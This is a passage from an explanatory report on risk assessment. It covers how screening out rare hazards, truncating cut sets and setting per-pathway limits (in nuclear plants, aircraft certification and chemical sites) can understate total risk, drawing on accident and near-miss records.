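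The 0.5 comes from the distribution the analyst assumes before seeing any data, and without it the estimate would be zero. With no events, the estimate depends entirely on that assumption and the length of the record. A 100-year record with no events would give 5 × 10⁻³ a year, and a single event in 400 years would triple the original estimate to 3.75 × 10⁻³. The distribution behind the original estimate has a 5th percentile of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year and a 95th of about 5 × 10⁻³, which again differ by a factor of about a thousand.

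The 400 years refer to sunspot records, since nobody measured the energy of solar flares in the seventeenth century. A much larger flare would need far larger sunspots, and no recorded sunspots could have powered a flare bigger than those of recent decades. This evidence is indirect, but it also gives a physical reason to think such flares may be much rarer than 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year.

The larger uncertainty is in the conditional core damage probability, about 10⁻⁶ or less, that Fiely and colleagues multiply by the flare frequency. The 400-year record supports only the frequency, and the probability comes from their judgement about how well the plant would cope. They use roughly the same probability for a moderate storm as for a giant flare that also disables control systems. If the probability for the giant flare were 10⁻⁵, its contribution would rise from 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ a year,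 above their threshold of 10⁻⁸.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A distribution of possible failure rates covers uncertainty within an analysis. The analysis itself may also be wrong, because of an arithmetic slip, a model that leaves something out or a mistaken theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks this possibility can matter more than the reported figure. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

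P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, then the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the overall probability. The overall probability is then about a thousand times the reported one.

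Ord and colleagues support the one in a thousand figure with several kinds of evidence. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model ignored a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

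Their main example is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk.

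Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. Part of the case relied on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk even lower, below 10⁻¹² a year. The example supports the claim that experts miss flaws, but it also shows that a conclusion can hold up after a flaw in the argument for it is corrected.

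Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is almost zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. This is their reply to the objection that an unknown error could just as well make the true risk lower. They also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that it is wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the 10 percent chance that it is right raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

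A harder problem is that P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, is nearly impossible to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculate how low it would have to be for the risk from CERN's Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flawed argument is 1 in 10,000, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15 percent. They think nobody could claim so low a figure without a substantial argument. But they have no argument for a higher figure either, so their formula gives a reason to distrust the reported risk estimate but no reliable replacement.

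A second argument that doesn't depend on the first reduces the chance that both fail. The physicists Giddings and Mangano took this approach to the fear that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. They argued that such a black hole should evaporate, and that one that didn't would probably keep an electric charge and so reveal its danger elsewhere in nature. If both arguments failed, they reasoned, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Their paper gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano cited a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, and objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far larger than that.

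The same formula applies to a reactor's screening decisions. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis of a hazard is badly wrong, and that the core damage frequency would then be 10⁻⁵ a year. The possible error adds 10⁻⁷ to the expected frequency. An estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁷ rises by about a tenth and stays below the usual US threshold of 10⁻⁶, but an estimate of 10⁻⁹ becomes about 100 times larger. A very low threshold is therefore useful only if the analysis is reliable enough to support it. With these figures, no hazard could pass Switzerland's 10⁻⁹ threshold once the possible error is included, however small its calculated frequency.

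### One mistake in many pathways

One wrong assumption can make many screening decisions wrong together, as with the ten pathways that relied on the same two barriers. The two contributions from solar flares, for instance, both depend on how well the plant copes without outside power. If the conditional core damage probability in both cases were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, their sum would rise from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The estimates for other hazards that mainly threaten the power supply would need correcting too.

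Suppose an analyst screens out 50 pathways, each with an estimated frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year. Each estimate has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, in which case the true frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year. The flaws might be unrelated, or all 50 estimates might depend on the same assumption.

| | Unrelated flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any estimate is wrong | 39% | 1% |
| Expected omitted remainder (per year) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
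| Chance that the remainder is at least 10⁻⁴ a year | Less than 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

The expected remainder is the same in both columns, 11 times the analyst's figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the flaws are unrelated, there will probably be only one or two mistakes, if any. If the flaw is shared, the analyst is very likely to be right about every pathway, but there is a 1 percent chance that the omitted pathways add up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, five times the US guideline for a plant's total core damage frequency.

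A shared assumption is also easier to check than 50 unrelated ones, because one careful review could correct all 50 estimates. Reviewers should therefore spend time on each assumption in proportion to the number of pathways that depend on it. Someone who reviews each pathway separately may never notice that a minor assumption appears in all of them.

### Does caution solve the problem?

Screening analysts have a good reply to much of this. They calculate a deliberately pessimistic frequency for a minor hazard rather than trying to estimate the true one. If even the pessimistic figure is below the threshold, the true frequency should be too.

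How much protection pessimistic assumptions give depends on which part of the estimate they apply to. Using the 95th percentile of a failure rate instead of its mean adds only limited protection. For a lognormal distribution, the 95th percentile is never more than about 3.9 times the mean, and for an extremely wide distribution it is below the mean. A margin of that size can absorb some uncertainty about a failure rate but not a hundredfold error in the model.

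Assuming that a safety system fails completely gives much stronger protection, because mistakes about the system's reliability then can't make the estimate too low. The Dutch analysts at Petten did this when they first assumed that every coincidence of two independent hazards would damage the core. Fiely and colleagues did something similar for meteorites by treating any plant within the damage radius as damaged. They could not do this for the giant solar flare, because assuming certain core damage would have given a result of 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year, more than 100,000 times their threshold. The case for screening out the flare therefore depends on the model of the plant, and caution about the flare's frequency cannot make up for an error in that model.

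Drouin and colleagues distinguish a bounding analysis, which covers the worst credible outcome and its likelihood, from one that is only conservative. For example, a bounding analysis might set the probability of human error to 1, while a conservative one uses a high estimate. They write that the level of conservatism is "generally the minimum required" to get below the screening criterion, and that analysts can try a less pessimistic estimate if a bounding one is too high. This is a sensible way to save work, but the hazards that pass only after several attempts have the least margin left. Analysts who refine high estimates but never recheck low ones will also tend to remove errors that overstate risk and leave those that understate it.

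They reject the common shortcut of dropping a hazard just because the plant meets its design basis or the NRC's standard review plan, since a full calculation might give a core damage frequency above the threshold. The NRC's 2020 guide nevertheless accepts compliance with the review plan as sufficient reason to drop a hazard. Meeting a design rule may be good evidence of safety, but it does not show how large the remaining risk is.

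Ord and colleagues argue that conservative inputs are not enough, because they do not correct a mistaken theory, model or calculation. Castle Bravo's yield, for example, was about twice the top of the predicted range. They recommend that other people repeat the calculation independently, and that analysts test a model of rare disasters against smaller, more common events. The meteorite formula can be tested this way because it predicts about 1.5 impacts a year by objects 3 to 10 metres across, which is often enough to compare with observations. A large mismatch would be a reason to distrust the formula, though a match would not prove it right for objects a kilometre wide. The flare estimate cannot be tested this way, since it comes from a count of zero and makes no prediction about smaller flares.

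## Have published risk estimates been too low because of omissions?

A published core damage frequency can be too low because analysts screened out pathways that mattered, failed to think of a pathway, or underestimated the frequency of one they included. Better screening rules would help only with the first error. Accident records can suggest that estimates were too low, but researchers can rarely tell from them which error was responsible. The clearest evidence is about truncation, because researchers can solve the same model with and without the low-frequency cut sets.

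### Cut sets against exact answers

Almost all reactor risk software once relied on cut sets, so analysts had no exact answer to compare their results with. Epstein and Rauzy (2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, obtained one with a binary decision diagram, which branches on whether each component works or has failed. If component E fails with probability p, then:

P(accident) = p × P(accident if E has failed) + (1 − p) × P(accident if E works)

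Repeating this for every component gives the exact probability, without dropping any cut sets or double-counting any overlap. But the diagram for a large model can be too big to fit in a computer's memory.

Their test model covered losses of outside power at a Japanese plant and had 181 accident sequences. The NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007) records the results, which Epstein presented to an advisory committee that year. The cut-set method gave values that were too low for 53 sequences and too high for 128. For nine sequences, the value was 50 to 100 percent too low. The ranking of the sequences by importance also changed.

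Truncation lowers the risk estimate. In an example from Epstein and Rauzy, an analyst keeps a thousand cut sets of 10⁻⁹ each and drops a million of 10⁻¹¹ each. The kept cut sets add up to 10⁻⁶ and the dropped ones to 10⁻⁵, so the analyst reports one-eleventh of the true total.

Adding the probabilities of overlapping cut sets overestimates the probability of system failure. Suppose a system fails if any three of its six components fail, and each component fails independently with a probability of 0.1. There are 20 sets of three, each with a probability of 0.001, so the sum is 0.02. The exact probability is 0.01585, so the sum is 26 percent too high.

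Leaving out successes also makes estimates too high. An accident sequence specifies which safety systems work and which fail, but cut sets contain only failures. If a sequence requires a system to work and the chance of that is 0.3, ignoring this condition makes the sequence look more than three times as frequent as it is.

The counts of 53 and 128 don't show whether the plant's total was too high or too low, because a few frequent sequences can outweigh many rare ones. A committee member asked whether the sequences with the largest errors, 100 to 300 percent, were all very rare, but Epstein could not remember. Any error above 100 percent must be an overestimate, since an estimate can't be more than 100 percent too low.

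Nusbaumer (2007), in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, made a similar comparison for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, using a diagram that covered about 3,650 component failures and other basic events. The usual method was accurate for accidents that start inside the plant but failed for external hazards and for radioactive releases after core damage, where the probabilities are much higher. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) also warns that double counting can be significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets. This double counting tends to overstate the risk from the external hazards that analysts do not screen out.

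### How much truncation leaves out

*Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (Rauzy, 2018) comes closest to measuring the effect of truncation alone. Rauzy solved three models, from one American and two European nuclear plants, at successively lower cut-offs. The table gives the share of each model's total that remained at each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Model 1 (total 4.8 × 10⁻⁴) | Model 2 (total 5.7 × 10⁻⁶) | Model 3 (total 3.9 × 10⁻⁶) |
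|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 11% | 19% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 94% | 37% | 51% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 60% | 78% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 99% | 78% | 92% |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.9% | 96% | 99% |

The totals come from the lowest cut-off he ran for each model, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁷, so they are not exact. They should be close, because the last tenfold reduction in the cut-off added less than half a percent to the total in every model.

In Model 2, a cut-off of 10⁻⁹ removes 40 percent of the risk, even though it is about 5,700 times smaller than the total. The cut sets just below it, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰, still contribute 77 percent as much as those in the tenfold band above. This ratio falls with each lower band, reaching 39 percent at the bottom of the list, so the total eventually levels off.

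An analyst who tested a few lower cut-offs would notice the missing 40 percent, and the tests can be quick. Rauzy's software solved Model 2 with a cut-off of 10⁻¹² in about 16 seconds on an ordinary PC. Older programs took far longer, so a published figure from one of them could be too low by tens of percent if its analysts used a high cut-off.

Rauzy also describes the splitting problem, which he calls the model refinement paradox. He adds that more detail can also lower the estimate because it can produce so many cut sets that the analyst has to raise the cut-off to finish the calculation.

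Even when the total is right, truncation can hide the importance of individual components. At a cut-off of 10⁻⁹, only 149 of Model 2's 2,312 basic events appear in any cut set. Suppose a starting event happens 0.1 times a year and causes harm if two parts fail, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The cut set has a frequency of 10⁻¹³ per year, so it is dropped. If a crew then removes one part for repair, the frequency rises a millionfold to 10⁻⁷, but an analyst who reuses the old list misses the increase. Epstein told the committee that the ranking of components can shift erratically with the cut-off even after the core damage frequency has settled.

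### Accidents against calculated frequencies

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics complained that risk models gave far lower accident frequencies than the world's historical record. According to Siu and colleagues, NRC Commissioner George Apostolakis started the project behind their guide partly because he worried that this comparison was oversimplified.

On a simple count, core damage accidents at commercial nuclear plants have been more than six times as frequent as the recent US median estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi. That is a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

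But a single tsunami damaged all three Fukushima reactors, so a statistical test that treats them as independent accidents exaggerates the evidence. The table below counts Fukushima as one accident, for a total of three, and shows how surprising that total would be at different average accident frequencies.

| Average accident frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
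|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 | 19% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 58% |

An average of 10⁻⁵ over the whole history of nuclear power is very hard to believe, but an average of 10⁻⁴, the limit Wheatley and colleagues give for older plants, is compatible with the record.

The comparison also sets recent calculations against accidents at plants as they were decades ago. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year for US plants between 1969 and 1979, about 46 times the recent median. If that estimate is right, Three Mile Island was unsurprising and is weak evidence about the risk at plants that have since been modified.

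The US record alone also cannot show whether published estimates have been too low. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the 3,840 or so reactor-years that Siu and colleagues used for large releases would produce an average of 0.19 core damage accidents, with about a 17 percent chance of at least one. Wheatley and colleagues list one such accident in the United States. A true frequency several times higher would fit that record just as well.

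### What near misses add

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they provide more data. Analysts call them precursors, meaning events that would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong. In 2011, for example, the earthquake and tsunami that led to the Fukushima Daiichi accident also hit Fukushima Daini, a neighbouring plant, and flooded it. One of Daini's four outside power lines still worked, and the operators prevented core damage.

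For each precursor, analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), then add these up and divide by the years of operation:

core damage frequency ≈ Σ CCDPᵢ / reactor-years

If a fleet had precursors with probabilities of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻³ in 1,000 reactor-years, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

Wheatley and colleagues used this method and found that the US core damage frequency fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island. They attribute the drop to modifications and lessons from the accident. Their results support current estimates below 10⁻⁴ for US plants, and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵. This is the best evidence against a large undercount in current US estimates.

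The new estimate is limited as evidence because its conditional probabilities come from risk models. The method can catch a starting event that a model omitted, since near misses are recorded whether or not the model included their starting events. But if the model omits a way for the event to get worse, the conditional probability will be too low, and so will the new estimate. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the models are complete and may not fully capture rare events more severe than the plants were designed for.

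They also cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30 percent of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010. This shows that omitted events do happen, but not that 30 percent of the risk was missing, since the omitted events could have been more or less dangerous than the rest. The percentage also doesn't separate events that analysts had screened out from events that nobody had considered.

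The estimates are rougher outside the United States because Wheatley and colleagues converted scores on an international severity scale into probabilities. For Eastern Europe, they estimate about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year even excluding Chernobyl, although plants there have probably improved since many of the events occurred.

### Fukushima and screening

A second complaint after Fukushima was that risk models had not predicted the accident. According to Siu and colleagues, Apostolakis thought this misunderstood the purpose of the models. A model estimates how often groups of accidents occur and does not forecast the next one. A fairer test is whether the plant's model included floods that disable the power supply, and what frequency it assigned to them.

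Item-by-item screening is to blame only if analysts considered such a flood, calculated a risk below their cut-off and dropped it. The accident alone cannot show that they did, because it would have happened in the same way if floods had been outside the model's scope, or if the model had included them at far too low a frequency.

Wheatley and colleagues write that all major accidents had forerunners, which makes it less plausible that nobody could have thought of them. They also find that external events beyond the plants' design basis, including Fukushima and a 2007 event at Kashiwazaki, raise the estimated core damage frequency for Japan, South Korea and India. Without these events, it would be similar to that of the United States and Western Europe. The problem therefore lies with external hazards, where analysts also do the most screening.

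Even so, small hazards that were correctly estimated probably do not explain Fukushima. Suppose the hazards screened out at each reactor in the world had a combined frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, as in the earlier example of ten hazards at 10⁻⁷ each. They would cause an average of 0.015 core damage accidents over 15,000 reactor-years. Even if all 68 hazards on EPRI's list were just below the usual US threshold at every reactor, the average would be only about one accident. A single flood that damages three reactors is better explained by one hazard that was much more likely than analysts believed, or that they never modelled.

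Screening can still make such an error last longer, because analysts have little reason to recheck a hazard they have dropped.

### Estimates that err high

Other parts of an assessment probably overstate the risk. In *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, Saunders and Burns (2014) replaced cautious assumptions in the fire models of three US plants with ones they considered more realistic. The table shows how each replacement changed the core damage frequency from fire.

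| Changed assumption | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire frequencies from 1991–2000 instead of 1968–2000 | −21% | −25% | −21% |
| More credit for rules on combustible materials | −3% | −11% | −7% |
| Newer data on false signals from damaged cables | −41% | −22% | −30% |
| Separate treatment of different electrical cabinets | −65% | −8% | −12% |
| Staff prevent fires from spreading through a room | −64% | −1% | −4% |
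| Cabinet fires release less heat | −69% | −72% | −34% |

Saunders and Burns tested each change separately, so the reductions overlap and can't be added together. The largest reductions are also the most disputed. For the heat release test, they assumed cabinet fires too small to damage the cables of concern, and that assumption itself removes much of the danger. Saunders and Burns work for ERIN Engineering, a consultancy that developed the cabinet method, which the NRC declined to endorse for regulatory decisions.

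The reductions from newer fire frequencies are better supported and still large compared with a screening threshold. If fires contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year at a plant, a 21 percent reduction is 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is more than the combined contribution of four hazards at the usual US screening limit of 10⁻⁶ a year.

Newer evidence can also raise the estimate. The original fire manual let analysts halve the probability of a false signal in circuits with a certain kind of transformer. Later tests by the NRC and EPRI did not support the reduction, and the NRC stopped accepting it.

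An overestimate of fire risk might offset an omission elsewhere, so the published total could be about right by chance. As fire models and data improved, the total would become too low, because the fire estimate would fall while the omitted pathways would still be missing.

### How much is due to screening one item at a time?

None of these studies isolates how screening hazards one at a time affects a published total. Rauzy's comparison isolates the effect of truncation, which applies a similar rule inside the model; the loss ranged from 2 to 40 percent at a cut-off of 10⁻⁹. The accident and near-miss data do not separate the effect of screened-out pathways from the effects of unforeseen pathways and wrong frequency estimates.

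Errors in the estimated frequencies can easily change the total more than truncation does. When Rauzy doubled the probability of every basic event in his three models, the totals rose by factors of about 10, 26 and 17. They rose this much because a cut set with four failures becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely when each failure becomes twice as likely. Real errors would rarely all run in the same direction, but Rauzy considers a factor of two realistic given how uncertain the data are. Restoring the 40 percent missing from Model 2 would raise its reported total by a factor of only 1.7.

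The few sums that analysts have published for external hazards are small, such as those for combined hazards at Paks and for solar flares and meteorites at the AP1000. But analysts chose which hazards to calculate, and these may not be typical of all the hazards they drop.

Leibstadt is a good candidate for a direct test because the plant's model seems to keep hazards that others leave out. Switzerland's screening limit is a thousand times lower than the usual American one, and Wheatley and colleagues list lightning, a solar storm and heavy rain among the starting events in the model. Analysts could remove every hazard that the American rule would allow them to drop, one at a time, and measure how much the total risk fell.

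## How can limits on single pathways protect the total?

If there are at most N pathways, keeping the risk from each one below T/N keeps the total below T. Setting this limit requires knowing N. Aircraft regulators derived their best-known safety number this way.

### One hundred ways to lose an aircraft

British regulators worked out the target for Concorde in the 1960s. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's own systems caused about 10 percent of them. So they decided that all catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

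To test an aircraft against that target directly, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators came to see as onerous and impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, whatever combination of failures and errors produces it. US and European regulators still use 10⁻⁹ as the limit for each catastrophic failure condition. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* acknowledges that regulators "arbitrarily" assumed about 100 such conditions per aircraft. It adds that engineers must analyse all of an aircraft's systems together before they can tell whether it meets the overall target.

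The table shows what happens when the true number is not 100.

| Catastrophic failure conditions | Highest total if each is at 10⁻⁹ (per flight hour) | Limit needed on each to keep the total at 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 250 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An aircraft with 250 conditions could have two and a half times the intended risk even if every condition passed. With 1,000 conditions, its systems alone could cause severe accidents as often as all causes combined did when the regulators set the target. The FAA also accepts calculated values of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per condition, which would raise the highest total for 250 conditions to 7.5 × 10⁻⁷.

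How often a catastrophe occurs also depends on the number of aircraft. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2024) quotes a 1982 book in which Lloyd and Tye worked out what 10⁻⁷ would mean in service. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer one of the 100 catastrophes about once in 33 years, which they considered close to "virtually never". Ladkin points out that fleets are now much larger, with 1,115 Boeing 787s in service, for example. At the same 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of that size with every condition at its limit would have a catastrophe about every three years.

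Over 30 years, each of those 100 conditions would have about a 10 percent chance of occurring. The FAA describes an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Each condition fits that description fairly well, but together they would cause about ten accidents.

Koopman (2024), in the same discussion, suggests that the limit could easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive, because newer aircraft may be more numerous, fly more hours and carry more equipment that can fail catastrophically. This is a rough guess that isn't based on a count of failure conditions. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA also plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, although the assumption of 100 failure conditions was for a typical large aircraft. If an air taxi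 has only 25, the limit is stricter than the target requires.

The FAA defends its numbers by citing the acceptable safety record of aircraft in service. It also says that the numbers are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them is not enough for approval. Manufacturers must also show, for instance, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. This requirement may explain much of the good record, since it forces designers to add backups regardless of the calculated frequency. Most conditions probably also occur far less often than the limit allows. The record is therefore good evidence that the whole approach works, but weak evidence that there are about 100 conditions.

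### Testing the sum as well

European aircraft rules limit one sum of probabilities directly. Some catastrophes require two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. For each failure the crew would notice, EASA limits the sum of the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it to 0.001. Five hidden failures with a probability of 0.0004 each would pass if the limit applied to each one separately, but together they exceed EASA's limit because their probabilities add up to 0.002. Splitting one of them into several less likely failures would not lower the sum.

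The US nuclear industry has a broader version for new reactor designs. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, published it in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019). The NRC endorsed a later 2019 edition, according to its *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022).

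Analysts using the method first group similar accident sequences into families. They compare the frequency and radiation dose of each family with a curve on which the acceptable frequency falls as the dose rises. They then add up the risk from all the families and compare the total with cumulative targets, including the NRC's health objectives.

Suppose the curve limits each family of accidents with a certain dose to 10⁻⁶ a year, and the cumulative target for all such accidents is 10⁻⁵ a year. Thirty families at 5 × 10⁻⁷ each would meet the curve's limit, but their total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ would exceed the cumulative target. The designer could then choose which families to make rarer, starting with the cheapest to fix. A design with only one family, at 5 × 10⁻⁶, would meet the cumulative target but exceed the limit for a single family. That limit is therefore still useful, because it stops a design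 from depending too heavily on one weak point.

*The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events* (Grabaskas, Chen and Denning, 2022) explains that the method also has a cut-off, with analysts evaluating sequences in detail down to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. They may still look at a rarer one, for example if a slightly stronger earthquake would disable much more equipment. But a limit on the sum covers only what analysts include. If they left out 100 families at 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year each, they would omit a total of 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, four times the cumulative target in the example.

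The method partly protects against overconfident estimates because analysts must consider the 95th percentile of a sequence's frequency. If the median is 10⁻⁷ a year and the 95th percentile is ten times higher, the sequence stays above the cut-off.

Grabaskas and colleagues worry that this protection is expensive. Estimates for extreme earthquakes are so uncertain that designers may have to impose special requirements on much more equipment, out of proportion to the risk to the public. The researchers explore an alternative that relies less on estimates of how often extreme events occur. Engineers would find the strongest shaking at which they are 95 percent confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5 percent. If that shaking is more than 1.67 times what the plant's designers planned for, the regulator would require nothing further for that sequence.

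This would spare analysts from defending frequencies that nobody knows well. But each sequence passes or fails, so there is no frequency to add to the others. If many of a plant's sequences passed narrowly, analysts would need a separate calculation to find their combined risk.

### Small changes over many years

A regulator who reviews each change to a nuclear plant separately can approve a large increase in risk a little at a time. Suppose the regulator accepts any change that adds less than 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency. A plant that starts at 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year and adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ with each change will exceed 10⁻⁴ a year after 56 changes.

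A percentage limit has the same weakness if the regulator measures each increase against the plant's risk at the time of the application. The risk doubles after 35 changes even if each application shows a rise of only 2 percent.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to a plant's licence that the owner supports with a risk assessment. Under the guide, each increase in risk should be small, and the owner should track the combined effect of the changes so that the NRC can consider it in later decisions.

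Adding up the increases from past applications may not be enough, because changes can interact. In the invented plant from the first section, each backup generator has a 0.02 probability of failing. Suppose the owner files two separate applications, each to test one generator less often, and each change raises that generator's failure probability to 0.03.

| Change | Probability that both generators fail | Core damage frequency from these failures (per year) |
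|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One generator | 0.0006 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both generators | 0.0009 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the analyst assesses each application against the original plant, each adds 4 × 10⁻⁷, for a sum of 8 × 10⁻⁷, but the real increase is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. The shortfall can be much larger when several changes weaken backups for the same function, so analysts should solve the model again with all the changes included.

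Regular updates to a nuclear plant's risk assessment give its operator an opportunity to check whether limits on single pathways still protect the total. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, a company with a combined licence, which covers both building and running a plant, must upgrade its risk assessment every four years until the plant shuts down permanently.

Tracking the total risk is harder when different companies make the changes. The FAA judges aircraft modifications case by case, and for some, the company only has to state that the existing safety assessment still applies. A company that modifies another manufacturer's aircraft may not have the original assessment, since the manufacturer can refuse to share it. It then has to write its own for the parts the change affects. The FAA's approach can work well for each modification and still leave nobody with an up-to-date total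 for the whole aircraft.

### Grouping before screening

Analysts can push a pathway below a threshold by splitting it, so some rules set how broadly events must be grouped before analysts compare a group's frequency with the threshold. US rules for a nuclear waste repository, for instance, warn against defining classes of events so narrowly that each one looks too rare to include. All credible earthquakes at the site would belong to one class, so an analyst could not exclude them one magnitude at a time.

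Aircraft engineers group failures by their effect. Suppose ten different combinations of failures could cause a total loss of flight controls, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. Each combination is below the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but the limit applies to the loss of control from all causes, so the fault tree adds the ten probabilities together. The total is 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit.

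An engineer could still split one risk into several, because EASA's definition of a failure condition takes account of the phase of flight. Loss of control during take-off and loss of control during cruise might then count as separate conditions. This can be reasonable, because the same failure may be survivable in one phase and not in the other. But if both would be catastrophic, separating them gives the same fault two allowances of 10⁻⁹ instead of one.

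An assessment may need to group pathways both by effect and by cause. Grouping by effect shows analysts how often a particular harm occurs by any route, while grouping by cause helps them notice when one broken barrier or one mistaken crew makes several pathways more likely at the same time.

Broad groups take more work because analysts who keep a group for further study also keep its trivial members. Grouping only reduces the number of items to screen, so analysts still need a limit on their sum.

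### Dividing a limit for a chemical site

Chemical and oil companies often use layer-of-protection analysis, a simplified method that takes one accident scenario at a time. The analyst multiplies the frequency of a starting event by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. For example, suppose:

- a faulty level gauge causes a tank to overfill once in 20 years
- the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten
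- the automatic shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred
- the spilled liquid ignites and kills a nearby worker one time in ten.

The frequency of a death is then:

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year

Companies often compare this result with a limit for a single scenario. If the limit is 10⁻⁵ a year, the tank needs no further protection. The method is quick and shows clearly whether another layer would help.

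A worker exposed to 40 such scenarios, however, has a 2 × 10⁻⁴ chance of dying each year. If the company will accept no more than 10⁻⁴ for any worker, the site exceeds that limit even though each scenario passes on its own. To prevent this, the company can divide the worker's limit among the scenarios, as aircraft regulators did. Each of the 40 would get 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the company would have to halve the tank's risk.

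Unlike the aircraft regulators, the company can count the scenarios at its own site, and it can do so separately for each worker. Someone who works near only ten of the hazards could face a risk of up to 10⁻⁵ from each and still be within the limit. If a single scenario could kill people across the whole site, the company would need a second limit for such scenarios, because a limit on each worker's risk doesn't account for how many could die together.

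The shares can be unequal. If scenario i gets a share wᵢ of a site limit T, its own limit is wᵢT, and the total stays within T as long as the shares add up to no more than 1. A company could give a larger share to a hazard that is very expensive to reduce and smaller shares to hazards it can fix cheaply.

Even when the limit is divided correctly, the frequency estimates can be wrong. If the alarm and the shut-off valve take their signal from the same faulty gauge, neither will work when the tank overfills. The true frequency is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻³ a year, a thousand times the calculated one.

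### A budget for omissions

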